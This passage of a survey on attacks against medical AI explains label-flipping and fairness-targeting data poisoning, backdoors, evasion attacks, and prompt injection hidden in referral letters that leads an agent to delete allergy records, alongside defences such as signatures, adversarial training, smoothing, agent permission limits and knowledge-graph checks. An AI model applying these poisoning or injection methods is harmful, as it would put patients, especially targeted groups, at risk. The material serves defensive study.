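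Several of the groups were too small for firm conclusions. The main results leave out patients over 80 because the test set had only 50 images of them. When the attack targeted girls and young women up to 20, who had 137 test images, their ν was −0.18, while boys and young men had a ν of 1.99. The attack appeared to harm only boys and young men, probably because the model could not reliably tell young patients' sex and too few of the girls had pneumonia to give a stable rate.

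The score is hard to interpret. When females were the target, ν was 3.91 for females and exactly −3.91 for males. A difference in percentage points would not normally be symmetrical, because males outnumber females and so lie closer to the average. The fit may mainly have captured whether a group was above or below average, not by how much. That could also explain why patients over 80 scored only 0.89 despite a large difference in their false negative rate. Whether small groups are more vulnerable also depends on the formula. Vulnerability fell steeply as group size rose under two other definitions the researchers tried, but had no significant relationship with group size under the one they chose.

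The raw error rates show that the attack needed many flipped labels. With half of the youngest group's pneumonia labels flipped, the model's false negative rate for that group was still 4 percentage points below the rate for all patients. With three-quarters flipped, it was 5 points above. This adds to the doubts about Abtahi and colleagues' scenario, in which about 250 poisoned images among a million make a model fail one demographic group. Flipping 250 labels would affect even half of a group's pneumonia cases only if the archive held no more than 500 of them.

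### How a model recognises a group without demographic data

The X-ray model treated the groups differently even though it received only images, with no field for age or sex. It could do so because X-rays contain this information. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) trained simple linear classifiers to predict patients' characteristics from the output of three public image encoders. On CheXpert, the AUC was 0.89 to 1.00 for sex, 0.78 to 0.90 for age and 0.68 to 0.78 for race. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (*Nature Medicine*) describes the same effect in models trained to find disease in X-rays, retinal images and skin photographs.

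A short calculation shows how label flipping exploits this. Let p be the probability that an image shows pneumonia, and g the probability, judging from the image, that a patient with pneumonia who has such an image belongs to the target group. If the attacker flips a share r of the group's pneumonia labels at random, a model that fits the recorded labels well learns the score

p × (1 − r × g).

Suppose three patients each have a p of 0.8, and r is 0.75. A small child whom the model can place in the target group with near certainty (g = 0.95) scores 0.23. A slightly built 22-year-old (g = 0.3) scores 0.62, and a 50-year-old (g = 0) still scores 0.80. The 22-year-old's reduced score shows why the attack spreads to neighbouring age groups. If the model could not infer anything about age from the image, g would be the same for everyone, and the attack would lower every patient's score a little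 instead of one group's score a lot.

*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) makes the same point about data of any kind. The attacker adds records that resemble one subpopulation and gives them all the same wrong label. The better a model can separate that subpopulation from the rest of the data, the less the attack harms its predictions for the rest.

Deleting the sex and age fields from a dataset therefore doesn't prevent the attack. Kulkarni and colleagues point out that it can even help the attacker, because a developer without demographic data cannot compare groups, while the attacker can use another model to guess each patient's group from the image. Removing the information from the encoder's output is harder. Askari and Golnari erased most of the information about age, sex and race that a linear classifier could detect, but a small neural network still identified sex from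 one encoder's output with an AUC of 0.994.

### Whether the harm is undetectable

The full title of *Hidden in Plain Sight* calls these attacks undetectable. In their conference slides, Kulkarni and colleagues use "undetectability" in a narrower sense than usual, to mean selectivity, or harm to the target group without an effect on overall performance. They detected the harm themselves by calculating each group's false negative rate on correctly labeled test images. A hospital that did the same would also find it, provided that the group was large enough and the labels were correct.

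AUC can hide the harm even when it is calculated within the group. If the model recognises every member of the group, flipping multiplies all their scores by the same factor, 1 − r. This leaves AUC unchanged, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. But the alert threshold stays the same, so more sick patients fall below it. The experiment's results are consistent with this explanation. Flipping 75% of labels did not significantly change the AUC for females or for the youngest group, but it significantly raised their false negative and false omission rates. The youngest group's AUC fell below the average only as the flipping rate went from 75% to 100%, when the training data no longer contained any patients from the group labelled as sick for the model to learn to rank above healthy ones.

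The threshold also affects how many labels the attacker has to flip. A recognisable patient with a p of 0.8 drops below a threshold of 0.5 once the attacker flips more than 37.5% of the group's positive labels. If the threshold is 0.2, the attacker has to flip more than 75%. A hospital can therefore make this attack harder by setting a lower threshold, but it will get more false alarms.

Comparing groups with each other can give false reassurance. The youngest patients started with a lower false negative rate than average, so at some flipping rate between 50% and 75%, their false negative rate would have matched the average. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that a well-resourced attacker could aim for that point. An auditor comparing groups would then see no gap, even though the model had become much worse for these patients. To find the harm, the auditor would have to compare the group's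 rate with its earlier rate.

Poisoned validation labels hide the bias less well than they seem to. In the invented test, suppose the attacker has also flipped the recorded labels of half the target group's 100 pneumonia cases, chosen at random. Because the choice is random, the model misses 60% of both the flipped and the unflipped cases. A tester who trusts the records finds 30 misses among the 50 remaining cases, so the false negative rate is still 60%. The false omission rate is less reliable. It falls from 6.9% to 3.4% because 30 of the missed patients are now recorded as healthy. In the retraining loop described earlier, by contrast, the false labels belonged to exactly those patients whom the model had missed. An attacker could imitate that loop by flipping only the faint cases that a model is likely to miss anyway. Flipping all 100 labels would leave no cases from which to calculate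 a false negative rate, but a large group with no recorded pneumonia should arouse suspicion.

Testing a model separately on each patient group, even with correct labels, would not reveal a backdoor unless the test data included the trigger. In *BadFair* (2024), the attacker adds a trigger only to training examples from the target group and gives those examples a wrong label. With this step alone, the trigger changed the model's answers for other groups almost as often, so the method adds a second step to make the model ignore the trigger in other groups.

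### Poisoning designed to maximise unfairness

Label flipping treats all of a group's sick patients alike, whereas the attacker described in *Adversarial Bias* (Chan and Tong, 2025) chooses each poisoned record for its effect. Chan and Tong assume two groups (S = 0 and S = 1), two possible outcomes (Y = 0 and Y = 1), and a model that receives each person's group as an input. The S = 1 group gets the favourable outcome more often in the original data. The model is as unfair as possible when it assigns outcome 1 to everyone with S = 1 and outcome 0 to everyone else, whatever their other characteristics.

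The attack builds up its poison in batches:

1. The attacker trains a stand-in model on the real data plus the poison so far.
2. A formula estimates whether adding records from group 0 or group 1 would widen the gap more.
3. The attacker finds real people in that group to whom the stand-in model gives the "wrong" answer, meaning one that differs from their group number.
4. The attacker adds copies of their records with the outcome set equal to the group number, and repeats the process until the budget runs out.

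The attacker makes 100 poisoned datasets in this way and keeps the one with the best balance between unfairness and accuracy.

Chan and Tong also prove a theorem about naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats every input as separate evidence. For each outcome y it calculates

P(y) × P(s | y) × P(x₁ | y) × P(x₂ | y) × …

where s is the person's group and x₁, x₂ and so on are the other inputs, and it picks the outcome with the larger product. The theorem compares the product for the outcome that matches the group with the product for the other outcome. The attacker adds poison until the two outcomes are equally common, so the first factor cancels. The poisoned records have inputs unrelated to the outcome, so with enough of them the factors for x₁, x₂ and the rest cancel as well. The remaining factor, for the group, grows without limit. With enough poison, the classifier is certain to ignore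 everything except the group.

An attacker may need a lot of poisoned data to make group outweigh the other inputs. Suppose a clean dataset has 1,000 people with each outcome, half of them from each group. The group factor is then 0.5 / 0.5 = 1, so group doesn't affect the prediction. If the attacker adds 1,000 people from group 1 with outcome 1 and 1,000 from group 0 with outcome 0, the factor for a person in group 1 becomes 0.75 / 0.25 = 3, which strong evidence from the other inputs can still outweigh. If the attacker instead adds 9,000 of each, the factor becomes 0.95 / 0.05 = 19, but 90% of the training data is then poisoned.

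The theorem covers only naive Bayes with unlimited poisoned records, so Chan and Tong tested the batch method on four kinds of model, using data about credit, drug use and reoffending, with gender as the group. In their main comparison, they added as many poisoned records as there were real ones. The gap between men's and women's error rates widened by 16 to 83 percentage points, usually far more than with earlier attacks. But accuracy fell by 4 to 42 points, and in most cases by more than 20. The attack is meant to keep performance acceptable so that nobody notices it, and a hospital would surely notice a loss of 20 points. The attack on X-ray labels is more worrying for medicine because, although less extreme, it left overall performance almost unchanged and did not need the group as an input.

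### Telling sabotage from ordinary bias

A large gap in error rates between patient groups is poor evidence of an attack. With no attacker involved, one model that Askari and Golnari trained wrongly labelled sick patients as healthy 16.7 percentage points more often when they were under 40 than when they were in the largest age group. For the model in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, the same error rate differed by about 20 points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. Abtahi and colleagues worry that staff would attribute a poisoned model's failures to such familiar disparities and not investigate.

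Unequal testing is one source of ordinary bias, because developers often record untested patients as healthy. *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024) compared testing rates at emergency departments in Boston and Ann Arbor. The study matched Black and White patients on age, sex, main complaint and urgency, which gave about 236,000 visits. In Boston, 10.3% of White patients and 9.5% of Black patients had a blood culture, a test for infection in the blood. Black patients were tested more often for troponin, a sign of heart damage, at 19.3% compared with 17.2% of White patients. Ann Arbor had similar differences.

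If infections were equally common in both groups, and staff chose whom to test without regard to who was infected, the blood culture gap would have roughly the same effect as an attacker flipping about 8% of Black patients' positive labels. Real staff test the patients who look ill, so the effect is probably smaller. The X-ray model's performance for the youngest patients went from better than average to worse only at flipping rates of 50 to 75%. If an auditor finds that half of one group's positive labels are wrong, a small difference in testing is therefore unlikely to be the cause, but a faulty labelling tool could be.

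*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) formally distinguishes poisoning from noise. A poisoning attacker has a limited budget and chooses which examples to alter, whereas noise enters by chance as the data are generated. Investigators should therefore look for signs that someone chose the affected records. The table lists what they would expect to find if a false "healthy" label came from poisoning and if it came from noise.

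| Evidence | Deliberate flipping | Unequal testing | Labelling mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original report or test | Shows the disease | Missing | Shows the disease, often in unusual wording |
| Edit history | A later change, or many entries from one account | Normal | Normal |
| Where errors cluster | Around an account, a date or a batch of files | Around a ward, a clinic or a testing rule | Around a labelling tool or one reader |
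| Other diseases | Usually unaffected | Affected wherever testing differs, in either direction | Affected if the same tool labelled them |

The original report is probably the most useful of these. An attacker who changes a label in the training file may not be able to change the radiologist's signed report in another system, and a mismatch between the two is easy to find. A mismatch does not prove malice, because software that extracts labels from reports makes the same kind of error. But that software should make the error for all patients whose reports use the same wording, not only for children.

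A normal edit history is weak evidence that the data are sound. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* warns that undertesting can go unnoticed because the record of where the data came from looks intact, and recommends asking who was tested, who was referred and which groups were more likely to be missing. Some sabotage would also leave that record looking intact, since an insider whose job is to assign labels can enter a false one the first time. If a manager restricted testing for one group, investigators could not tell from the data whether this was sabotage or a bad policy, and would need emails, minutes or witnesses.

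Software can search for false labels. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) studied an attack that plants a backdoor by changing only labels, using small everyday photographs. Its check flags an image if its label disagrees with those of the most similar images. When a model trained on the poisoned labels judged similarity, the check was little better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.546 on one pair of classes. With a public encoder that had not been trained on the labels, the AUC was 0.967. But the attacker had flipped only 3% of all labels. If an attacker flips 75% of the pneumonia labels in a group of children, the images most similar to a sick child's may be those of other sick children with false labels, in which case the check would find nothing wrong. The check also does not identify who made the errors it finds.

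Another clue is whether models trained on other archives show the same gap. They may if it reflects ordinary disparities in care, which exist at many hospitals, but a gap caused by tampering with one archive should appear only in models trained on that archive. Testing the suspect model on another hospital's patients is not enough, because the bias in the X-ray experiment also appeared in tests on outside collections.

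The cause of a model's bias affects how to repair it, as well as any prosecution. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that changing the make-up of a chest X-ray dataset cut the gap in false negative rates between Black patients on Medicaid and White patients by a third. But if someone is falsifying a group's labels, collecting more data from the same source would only add more false labels.

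### Unequal resistance to evasion attacks

Evasion can also harm some groups more than others. Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, call this robustness bias. A model may be equally accurate for two groups even though patients in one group are closer to its decision threshold. In the invented sepsis score, an alert goes off when z is above zero. If sick patients in one group typically score 1.5 and those in another 0.6, the model flags both, but a perturbation that lowers z by 0.8 stops the alerts only for the second group.

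Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, measured the effect on US income records rather than patient data. Their models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, and the attack altered numbers such as age and working hours. Before the attack, a small neural network predicted the higher income for men 18.6 percentage points more often than for women. Under the strongest attack the gap grew to 24.2 points, although the attacker was only trying to cause errors and wasn't targeting either sex.

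Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked examples to help it resist them, prevented about 90% of that growth. But it left the original gap almost unchanged, at 18.3 points on clean data.

Rivas and Frank then added a penalty for the gap itself, which cut it roughly in half under attack. This had a side effect that matters more in medicine than in income prediction. Before the penalty, the network had correctly identified high earners 9.9 points more often among men than among women. Afterwards it did so 9.8 points more often among women. The reason is that the share of people a model flags depends on how common the condition is:

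share flagged = share with the condition × share of them caught + share without it × share of them falsely flagged.

Suppose 20% of one group and 10% of another have a disease, and a model catches 90% of sick patients and falsely flags 10% of healthy ones in both. It flags 26% of the first group and 18% of the second, and both rates are appropriate. If the model were forced to flag only 18% of the first group but still falsely flagged 10% of its healthy patients, it would miss half of the group's sick patients instead of a tenth. Hospitals should therefore equalise the share of sick patients missed in each group rather than the share of all patients flagged.

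Robust training can also protect some diagnoses better than others. *GF-Score* (2026) cites earlier work in which accuracy under attack differed by more than 30 percentage points between the categories a model had to recognise. Those categories were not groups of people, but if a disease mainly affects one group, weaker protection for that diagnosis could put the group at a disadvantage.

Poisoning could make a group easier to attack later, even if the model still diagnoses its members correctly. If an attacker flips a quarter of a recognisable group's positive labels, a patient's score falls from 0.8 to 0.6, still above a threshold of 0.5. But z falls from 1.39 to 0.41, so in a simple model like the sepsis score, a perturbation less than a third as large could now hide the disease. Testing the model on patients from the group whose inputs have not been altered would show no extra missed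 diagnoses.

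## Protecting the input and the model at the time of use

A hospital usually can't retrain a model it has bought, but it can control what data reaches the model and how its output is used. Several of these measures don't change the model's weights. They work well against an intruder who alters data in transit to the model, but much less well against an attacker who creates the data.

### Hashes and signatures

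A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint called a hash, which for SHA-256 is 256 bits long. The same file always gives the same hash, a change to one pixel gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A scanner can compute the hash of a CT scan at capture, and software in front of the model can compute it again later. If the two hashes match, the file has not changed in between. The check detects forged tumours and perturbations too faint to see equally well, so it does not need updating for new attacks.

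An intruder who can replace the scan might also replace a hash stored beside it. A digital signature prevents this because the scanner signs the hash with a private key that never leaves the machine, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm which scanner signed it. The signature should also cover the patient's identity and the time, because otherwise an intruder could swap two patients' scans and both signatures would still be valid. The DICOM standard for medical images includes a way to attach signatures, but the scanner, the archive and the AI product all have to support it.

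Routine processing complicates signature checks. An archive may compress an image, correct a misspelled name or remove personal details before sending the file to a vendor, and each step changes the file's hash. The software that makes the change therefore has to check the old signature and add its own, so an intruder who controls any one of these systems can sign a forgery. The last check should come immediately before the model, because Wiedeman and Wang describe malware that intercepts a signal just before analysis.

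Authenticated transfer protects data while they move between machines. The two machines prove their identities to each other with certificates, then encrypt what they exchange. If the encryption worked properly, the small computer that Mirsky and colleagues placed beside the CT scanner could not have altered scans unnoticed. For a scanner too old to encrypt, a small gateway can sign and encrypt the data, leaving only the cable between the two exposed.

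A valid signature shows that a file has not changed since it was signed, but not that its contents were accurate at the time. If an ophthalmologist sticks an adversarial patch on the camera lens, the camera signs a genuine photograph of the patch. If a nurse enters a lactate of 1.2 instead of 3, the record system signs 1.2. A dishonest clinic can sign its own forged scans, although the signature does identify the clinic. When a scan arrives from outside on an unprotected disc, the hospital can sign it on arrival, but this protects the scan only from then on.

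The model file needs the same check. A signed hash would detect an edit that put false facts into a language model's weights, as in Han and colleagues' experiment, but only if someone made the edit after the vendor signed the file.

### Plausibility checks and earlier records

Values that are false from the start call for a different kind of check, one that asks whether an entry makes sense. A range check rejects a heart rate of 900. Checks between values can catch subtler changes. Blood acidity, for instance, follows from two other measurements:

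pH = 6.1 + log₁₀(bicarbonate / (0.03 × carbon dioxide)).

With a bicarbonate of 24 millimoles per litre and a carbon dioxide pressure of 40 millimetres of mercury, the Henderson–Hasselbalch equation gives a pH of 7.40. If someone lowers only the bicarbonate to 15, the equation gives 7.20 while the record still has 7.40. Real measurements disagree a little, so the software needs some tolerance, but a gap of 0.2 is worth checking. An attacker can evade the check by changing all three values together, but this takes more edits and may move the model's score away from the result the attacker wants.

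The false sepsis readings would pass both kinds of check, because a lactate of 1.2 and a heart rate of 92 are ordinary values that do not contradict each other. Only the patient's earlier results might reveal them. If her lactate was 3.4 an hour ago, a reading of 1.2 is odd. Many laboratories already make such comparisons, called delta checks, to catch mislabelled tubes. But treatment also lowers lactate, so it is sensible to repeat a flagged test rather than discard the result. Values change fastest in very sick patients, so a strict threshold would interrupt staff most often about the patients who most need their attention.

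Earlier scans help in a similar way. Software that compares anatomy can detect that today's X-ray belongs to someone else, and a nodule that disappears between March and May without treatment suggests a mistake or a forgery. An added tumour is harder to detect because real tumours also appear between scans. Software can also compare referral letters with the patient's record. If a letter states that a specialist ruled out a penicillin allergy but the hospital's record still lists one, the software should show the doctor both statements. None of these checks work for a new patient with no earlier scans or records.

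### Adversarial training

A perturbation of a few brightness levels passes every plausibility check, and a signature will not catch it if the attacker controls the source. Here the model itself has to be harder to fool. Adversarial training is the best-known way to do this. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the loss small on the training records. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the loss small on the worst permitted version of each record:

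choose w to minimise the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum of L(w, x + d, y) over every d no larger than ε ].

The evasion attacker tries to solve the maximization inside the brackets, while the developer tries to solve the minimization outside it. The software approximates the maximum with projected gradient descent, the attack in small steps described earlier, and then updates the model's weights using the altered record. A ten-step attack adds ten gradient calculations to the one that each update already needs, so training takes roughly 11 times as much computing.

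The developer cannot avoid that extra work by making the altered images once and reusing them. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (Balli, Stendardo and colleagues, 2026) found that retraining on images altered in advance did not make the model more robust. As the model's weights change, the old perturbations are no longer the most damaging ones.

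Accuracy on normal patients often suffers too. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, trained networks on five public sets of small medical images. They used a version of adversarial training called TRADES, which minimises

L(w, x, y) + β × D(output for x, output for x + d),

where D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. A larger β buys more stability at the expense of accuracy on clean images, and the researchers set it to 5. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each category, on the two sets for which they discuss the loss in most detail.

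| Test images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, clean | 88.6% | 76.1% |
| Tissue slides, degraded | 24.9% | 45.8% |
| Retinal scans, clean | 82.9% | 72.6% |
| Retinal scans, degraded | 27.7% | 60.9% |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean images by 2 to 12 percentage points across all five datasets. Under a strong attack that could change each pixel value by up to 4/255, the ordinary models' accuracy fell to almost zero, while the adversarially trained models' accuracy stayed between 57% and 74%. The adversarially trained models were also more robust to blur, noise and compression on every dataset except the pneumonia chest X-rays. A hospital with varied or ageing scanners might accept the lower accuracy on clean images for that robustness alone.

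Mouton and colleagues also ran an experiment that helps to explain the loss of accuracy. They altered each training image very slightly so that one model classified it as a different, randomly chosen category, then labelled the image with that wrong category. To a radiologist, the images would have looked ordinary but mislabelled. A second model trained on them still correctly classified 59% of genuine tissue slides (guessing would give 11%) and 82% of pneumonia X-rays (guessing would give 50%). It must have learned from patterns that help with diagnosis but that people can't see and tiny perturbations can reverse. Adversarial training discourages a model from using these patterns, so the model loses some accuracy.

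The images were only 32 pixels wide, so the exact figures may not carry over to full-size scans, but other work supports the direction of the effect. *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025) notes that such methods usually lose some performance on clean data, and Wiedeman and Wang found a considerable loss on 12-channel heart tracings but only a slight one on single-channel tracings.

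Balli and colleagues report an exception. Adversarial training cut the success rate of one strong attack on their model from 52% to 7%, with no measurable loss on the model's task. The model judges the quality of CT images so that physicists can choose a lower radiation dose, and it learned from scans of a plastic block containing small cylinders. Performance may have held up because finding a cylinder in a plastic block is much simpler than finding disease in a patient. A simpler attack with larger perturbations still succeeded about 60% of the time at its peak, compared with about 75% before adversarial training.

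Wiedeman and Wang propose an alternative that takes less computation. They train several networks to rely on different features, partly by giving each one a different band of frequencies from the heart tracing, and treat disagreement between the networks as a warning. Training each network took almost six hours, and the step that makes the networks differ added about 10 minutes to that. When the networks disagree, the tracing can be sent to a cardiologist, though the method doesn't necessarily give the right answer under attack.

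### Detecting altered inputs

An input detector is designed to detect attacked images without changing the diagnostic model. As mentioned earlier, a little random noise often restores an attacked image's original diagnosis, and Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska based their detector on this. The software adds noise to the image eight times, takes the median change in the model's output, and raises an alarm if the change is more than twice the usual spread for clean images. It needs no training and only nine runs of the model per image.

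Averaged over three networks, three kinds of image and four attacks, the detector caught 94.8% of attacked images and wrongly flagged 3.0% of clean ones. The test reasonably left out attacks that had failed to change the diagnosis. It also left out images that the model had misread before any attack, which a hospital could not do. The researchers expect the detector to do worse on patch attacks.

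A false alarm rate of 3% is a problem when attacks are rare. If one scan in 10,000 has been tampered with, a hospital that runs the detector on 10,000 scans will get about 300 false alarms and probably one real one. Staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms. The detector would make more sense where attacks are more likely and a second look takes little effort, such as when an insurer checks photographs submitted with claims.

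Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska argue that nobody could craft an attack adapted to their detector, but report no test of this claim. Any detector has to withstand attackers who know about it, because they can look for inputs that fool both the detector and the model.

Loughzali and colleagues show how much that knowledge can matter. They tested six defences for the image tokenizers discussed earlier, and none repaired every failure. Adding noise to the image raised the AUC for direct classification with MedITok from 0.104 to 0.828 under a strong attack, but barely helped two of the other tokenizers. Three defences that retrained part of the tokenizer had AUCs of 0.858 or more against ready-made attacks on the rebuilt images. When the attacker took the defence into account, the AUC fell to about zero on three of the four tokenizers.

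### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing also adds noise to the image, but it gives a mathematical guarantee that no cleverer attacker can overturn. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier f and define a new one:

g(x) = the answer that f gives most often for x + noise,

where the noise in each pixel value is random, with a standard deviation of σ. Let p_A be the share of noisy copies that get the most common answer and p_B the share that get the runner-up. Then g gives the same answer for every image within a distance R of x, where

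R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each value.

Suppose σ is 0.25, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and f calls 90% of the noisy copies "pneumonia" and 10% "healthy". Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so

R = 0.125 × 2.56 = 0.32.

The proof uses the worst classifier that would still give those percentages, which divides all possible images with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's perturbation. For that classifier, a perturbation of length s lowers the pneumonia share from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − s/σ), where Φ is the cumulative area under the standard normal curve. A perturbation of length 0.16 lowers the share from 90% to 74%, and one of length 0.32 lowers it to 50%, where the answer could flip. With any other classifier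 that gives those percentages, the share stays at least as high under the same perturbation.

The hospital has only the image it received, which may have been altered, but the guarantee still applies because distance is the same in both directions. If the original image lies within 0.32 of the received one, g gives both the same answer.

Unfortunately, 0.32 is tiny. The attack on Finlayson and colleagues' classifiers could change every value by 0.02. In a colour image 224 pixels on each side, that perturbation has a length of

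0.02 × √150,528 = 7.8,

about 24 times the certified radius. A perturbation spread evenly over the whole image would have to stay below 0.0008 per value to fit inside, about a fifth of one brightness level. The guarantee does cover a change of 0.02 in up to 256 of the 150,528 values.

More agreement between the noisy copies would not close the gap. Even if 100,000 copies all got the same answer, the software could conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p_A is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of 0.95. Reaching 7.8 would require noise with a standard deviation of about 2, twice the whole range from black to white. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images can tolerate more noise before their content disappears. But the length of an attack that changes every value also grows with image size, so a higher-resolution scan does not help much.

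More noise also makes the classifier less accurate. On ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 categories, accuracy was 67% with noise of 0.25, and 49% of images were both correctly classified and certified within a radius of 0.5. With noise of 1.0, accuracy fell to 44%, and 12% of images were correctly classified and certified within a radius of 3.

Randomized smoothing is also slow. *RRISE* (2026) reports that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images, with up to 100,000 noisy copies each, takes more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, or nearly two minutes per image. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the outcome directly, which should make certification much faster. According to *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026), smoothing usually gives useful guarantees only if the underlying model was trained on noisy images, so a hospital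 that applies it to an ordinary product will probably gain very little.

A guaranteed answer can still be wrong. One of Loughzali and colleagues' systems certified at least 98% of chest X-rays and retinal photographs while its accuracy was 50%, the same as guessing. A model that labelled every patient healthy would be certified for all of them. *CalCErt* (2026) describes certification in medical imaging as a recent field and tries to certify the reliability of a model's stated confidence as well as its answer. For now, smoothing is suited to defending against attacks that are both faint and small in total, but most published attacks on medical images are not small in total.

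### Instructions, permissions and approval for language models

None of this mathematics covers a sentence hidden in a referral letter, because the sentence can be any length. Developers instead try to separate instructions from data by putting the letter between markers and telling the model to treat everything inside as material to summarise. A hospital can also find and remove text that a human reader would not see, for example by comparing the words its software extracts with those visible on the printed page. These steps make an attack harder, but they can't guarantee that the model will ignore an instruction in the letter.

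Simple instructions have given limited protection against prompt injection. Clusmann and colleagues told their four models to answer in line with ethical behaviour and repeated the attacks on cancer images. Successful injections fell from 64.8% to 27.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (from 35 to 15 of 54 scenarios), but the instruction did not help GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus or Reka Core. Using a second copy of the model to look for malicious content and correct the first answer did not help those three either, even when combined with the instruction. Later models may respond better.

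A stronger arrangement splits the job between two models. The first reads the letter but has no tools, and can only fill in a form with fixed fields, such as a drug name from the hospital's list and "yes", "no" or "unknown" for an allergy. The second model can use tools but receives only the form. Since no field can hold a command to delete the allergy record, such a command in the letter cannot reach the second model. A false "no" for the allergy can still get through, so the form needs checking against the patient's record.

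Restricting an agent's permissions limits the harm when the model follows a malicious command. An agent that summarises referral letters needs to read one patient's notes, but it does not need to open other patients' records, send messages or delete an allergy. The record system should enforce these limits through the agent's account, because an attacker can override a rule that exists only in the prompt. The account should also have no more rights than the person the agent is working for. Otherwise, an outside clinic or a patient can use the agent's extra rights.

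Some agents have to write to the record to be useful, and the hospital can require a clinician's approval when they do. The approval screen should show the drug, dose and patient as the record system will store them, next to the original letter. The approval should apply only to that exact order, so that the agent can't change the dose afterwards. If the agent asks for approval of every trivial step, clinicians will start clicking without reading. It is better to let it look things up freely and require approval only for prescriptions, deletions and messages that leave the hospital.

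### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

Another safeguard checks the model's answer against known medical facts, regardless of how the model went wrong. Alber and colleagues tested this after other remedies for their poisoned models had failed. They used a knowledge graph, a database that stores each fact in three parts, such as "aspirin / may treat / headache". Their graph held 21,706 medical concepts and 416,302 relationships.

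The check has four steps:

1. A language model, GPT-4 in the experiment, picks out the medical claims in an answer and writes each one in the same three-part form.
2. Software turns the parts into embeddings and finds the closest entries in the graph, so that "lung cancer" matches "lung carcinoma".
3. It looks for the matched relationship in the graph and treats the claim as false if it is missing.
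4. If the claim was negative, it reverses the verdict. "Aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke" counts as true because the graph has no entry saying that aspirin treats it.

The check caught 91.9% of the passages that contained harmful content, and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful, giving an F1 score of 85.7%. NYU Langone, the hospital where some of the researchers work, reports that the check ran in near-real time in a simulation.

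These results look weaker for everyday use. The paper's supplement also gives an overall accuracy of 78.1%. Together, the figures imply that about 71% of the test passages were harmful and that the check flagged more than half of the harmless ones. If a hospital's model wrote 1,000 answers, 50 of them harmful, the check would at the same rates catch 46 of the harmful answers and also flag about 540 of the 950 harmless ones. That might be acceptable for reviewing a suspect model before launch, but a doctor would not tolerate it on a ward.

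The check's reliability depends heavily on how complete the graph is. When Alber and colleagues used another medical database instead, the check caught slightly more harmful passages (94.5%), but only because that database lacked most true relationships, such as the link from appendicitis to appendectomy, so the software flagged nearly everything. The graph also has to be updated as medicine changes, or the check will mark newly approved treatments as false.

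Attackers can also target the graph. Alber and colleagues' graph came from software that extracted facts from published papers. In *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues investigated whether someone could corrupt such graphs with a paper written by a language model. A graph of general facts also cannot show whether a particular patient is allergic to penicillin. Relationships such as "may treat" and "may cause" do not appear to cover doses either, so an answer that doubled a safe dose could pass the check.

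### Attack tests run by AI agents

Few hospitals have staff who can test whether these defences work. Eniolade's experiment suggests that AI agents could do this more cheaply. The agents ran four security tests on clinical risk models, which measured resistance to a one-step gradient attack, resistance to an attack that gradually moves a patient's values towards the decision threshold, how hard it is to tell from the model who was in its training data, and whether its probabilities match real outcomes. Each agent worked in an isolated container and combined the results into a score out of 100.

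Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the two agents that completed every run, never needed more than nine rounds of commands. GPT-4o, an older model, failed seven of its 18 runs and accounted for $27 of the roughly $47 spent. In one run it made an arithmetic mistake when combining the results, and in another it submitted an empty file. A plausible but wrong score is harder to notice than an empty file, so a hospital should run the test several times and compare the scores.

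Eniolade graded the agents on reproducing known numbers, not on finding new weaknesses. The recipe the agents followed could not calculate gradients for some of the models, so it used a simple stand-in model to guess the direction of attack. The adversarially trained models then scored a perfect 1.0 for resistance. As Eniolade acknowledges, these models may have been robust, or the stand-in may have pointed the attack in a useless direction, in which case even a poor defence would have scored well.

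Two of the tests also used the model's training data, which a vendor is unlikely to share. A hospital could still have an agent test a copy of the product by submitting inputs and reading the outputs, if its contract allows.

### Measures for the hospital and measures for the vendor

The division depends mainly on whether a measure changes the weights. The table sorts the measures by who can put them in place.

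| Measure | Who can add it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted transfer and signed data | Hospital | Scanners, or gateways beside them, can hold keys |
| Plausibility checks and comparison with earlier records | Hospital | The software can reach the record before the model runs |
| Limits on an agent's permissions, approval of orders | Hospital | The record system enforces them |
| Knowledge-graph check | Either | Someone keeps the graph current and reviews the flags |
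| Noise-based input detector | Either | The product returns a score and allows repeated runs |
| Signed model file | Both | The vendor signs it and the hospital checks it |
| Adversarial training, varied ensembles, smoothing | Vendor | The vendor retrains and retests the model |
| Training a language model to favour its own instructions | Vendor or model developer | Later versions keep the behaviour |

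When a product runs on the vendor's machines, the hospital can't carry out some protections itself. It can sign the scan it sends, but it can't check the signature again just before the model reads the image or confirm which weights produced the answer. Its contract has to require the vendor to do both.

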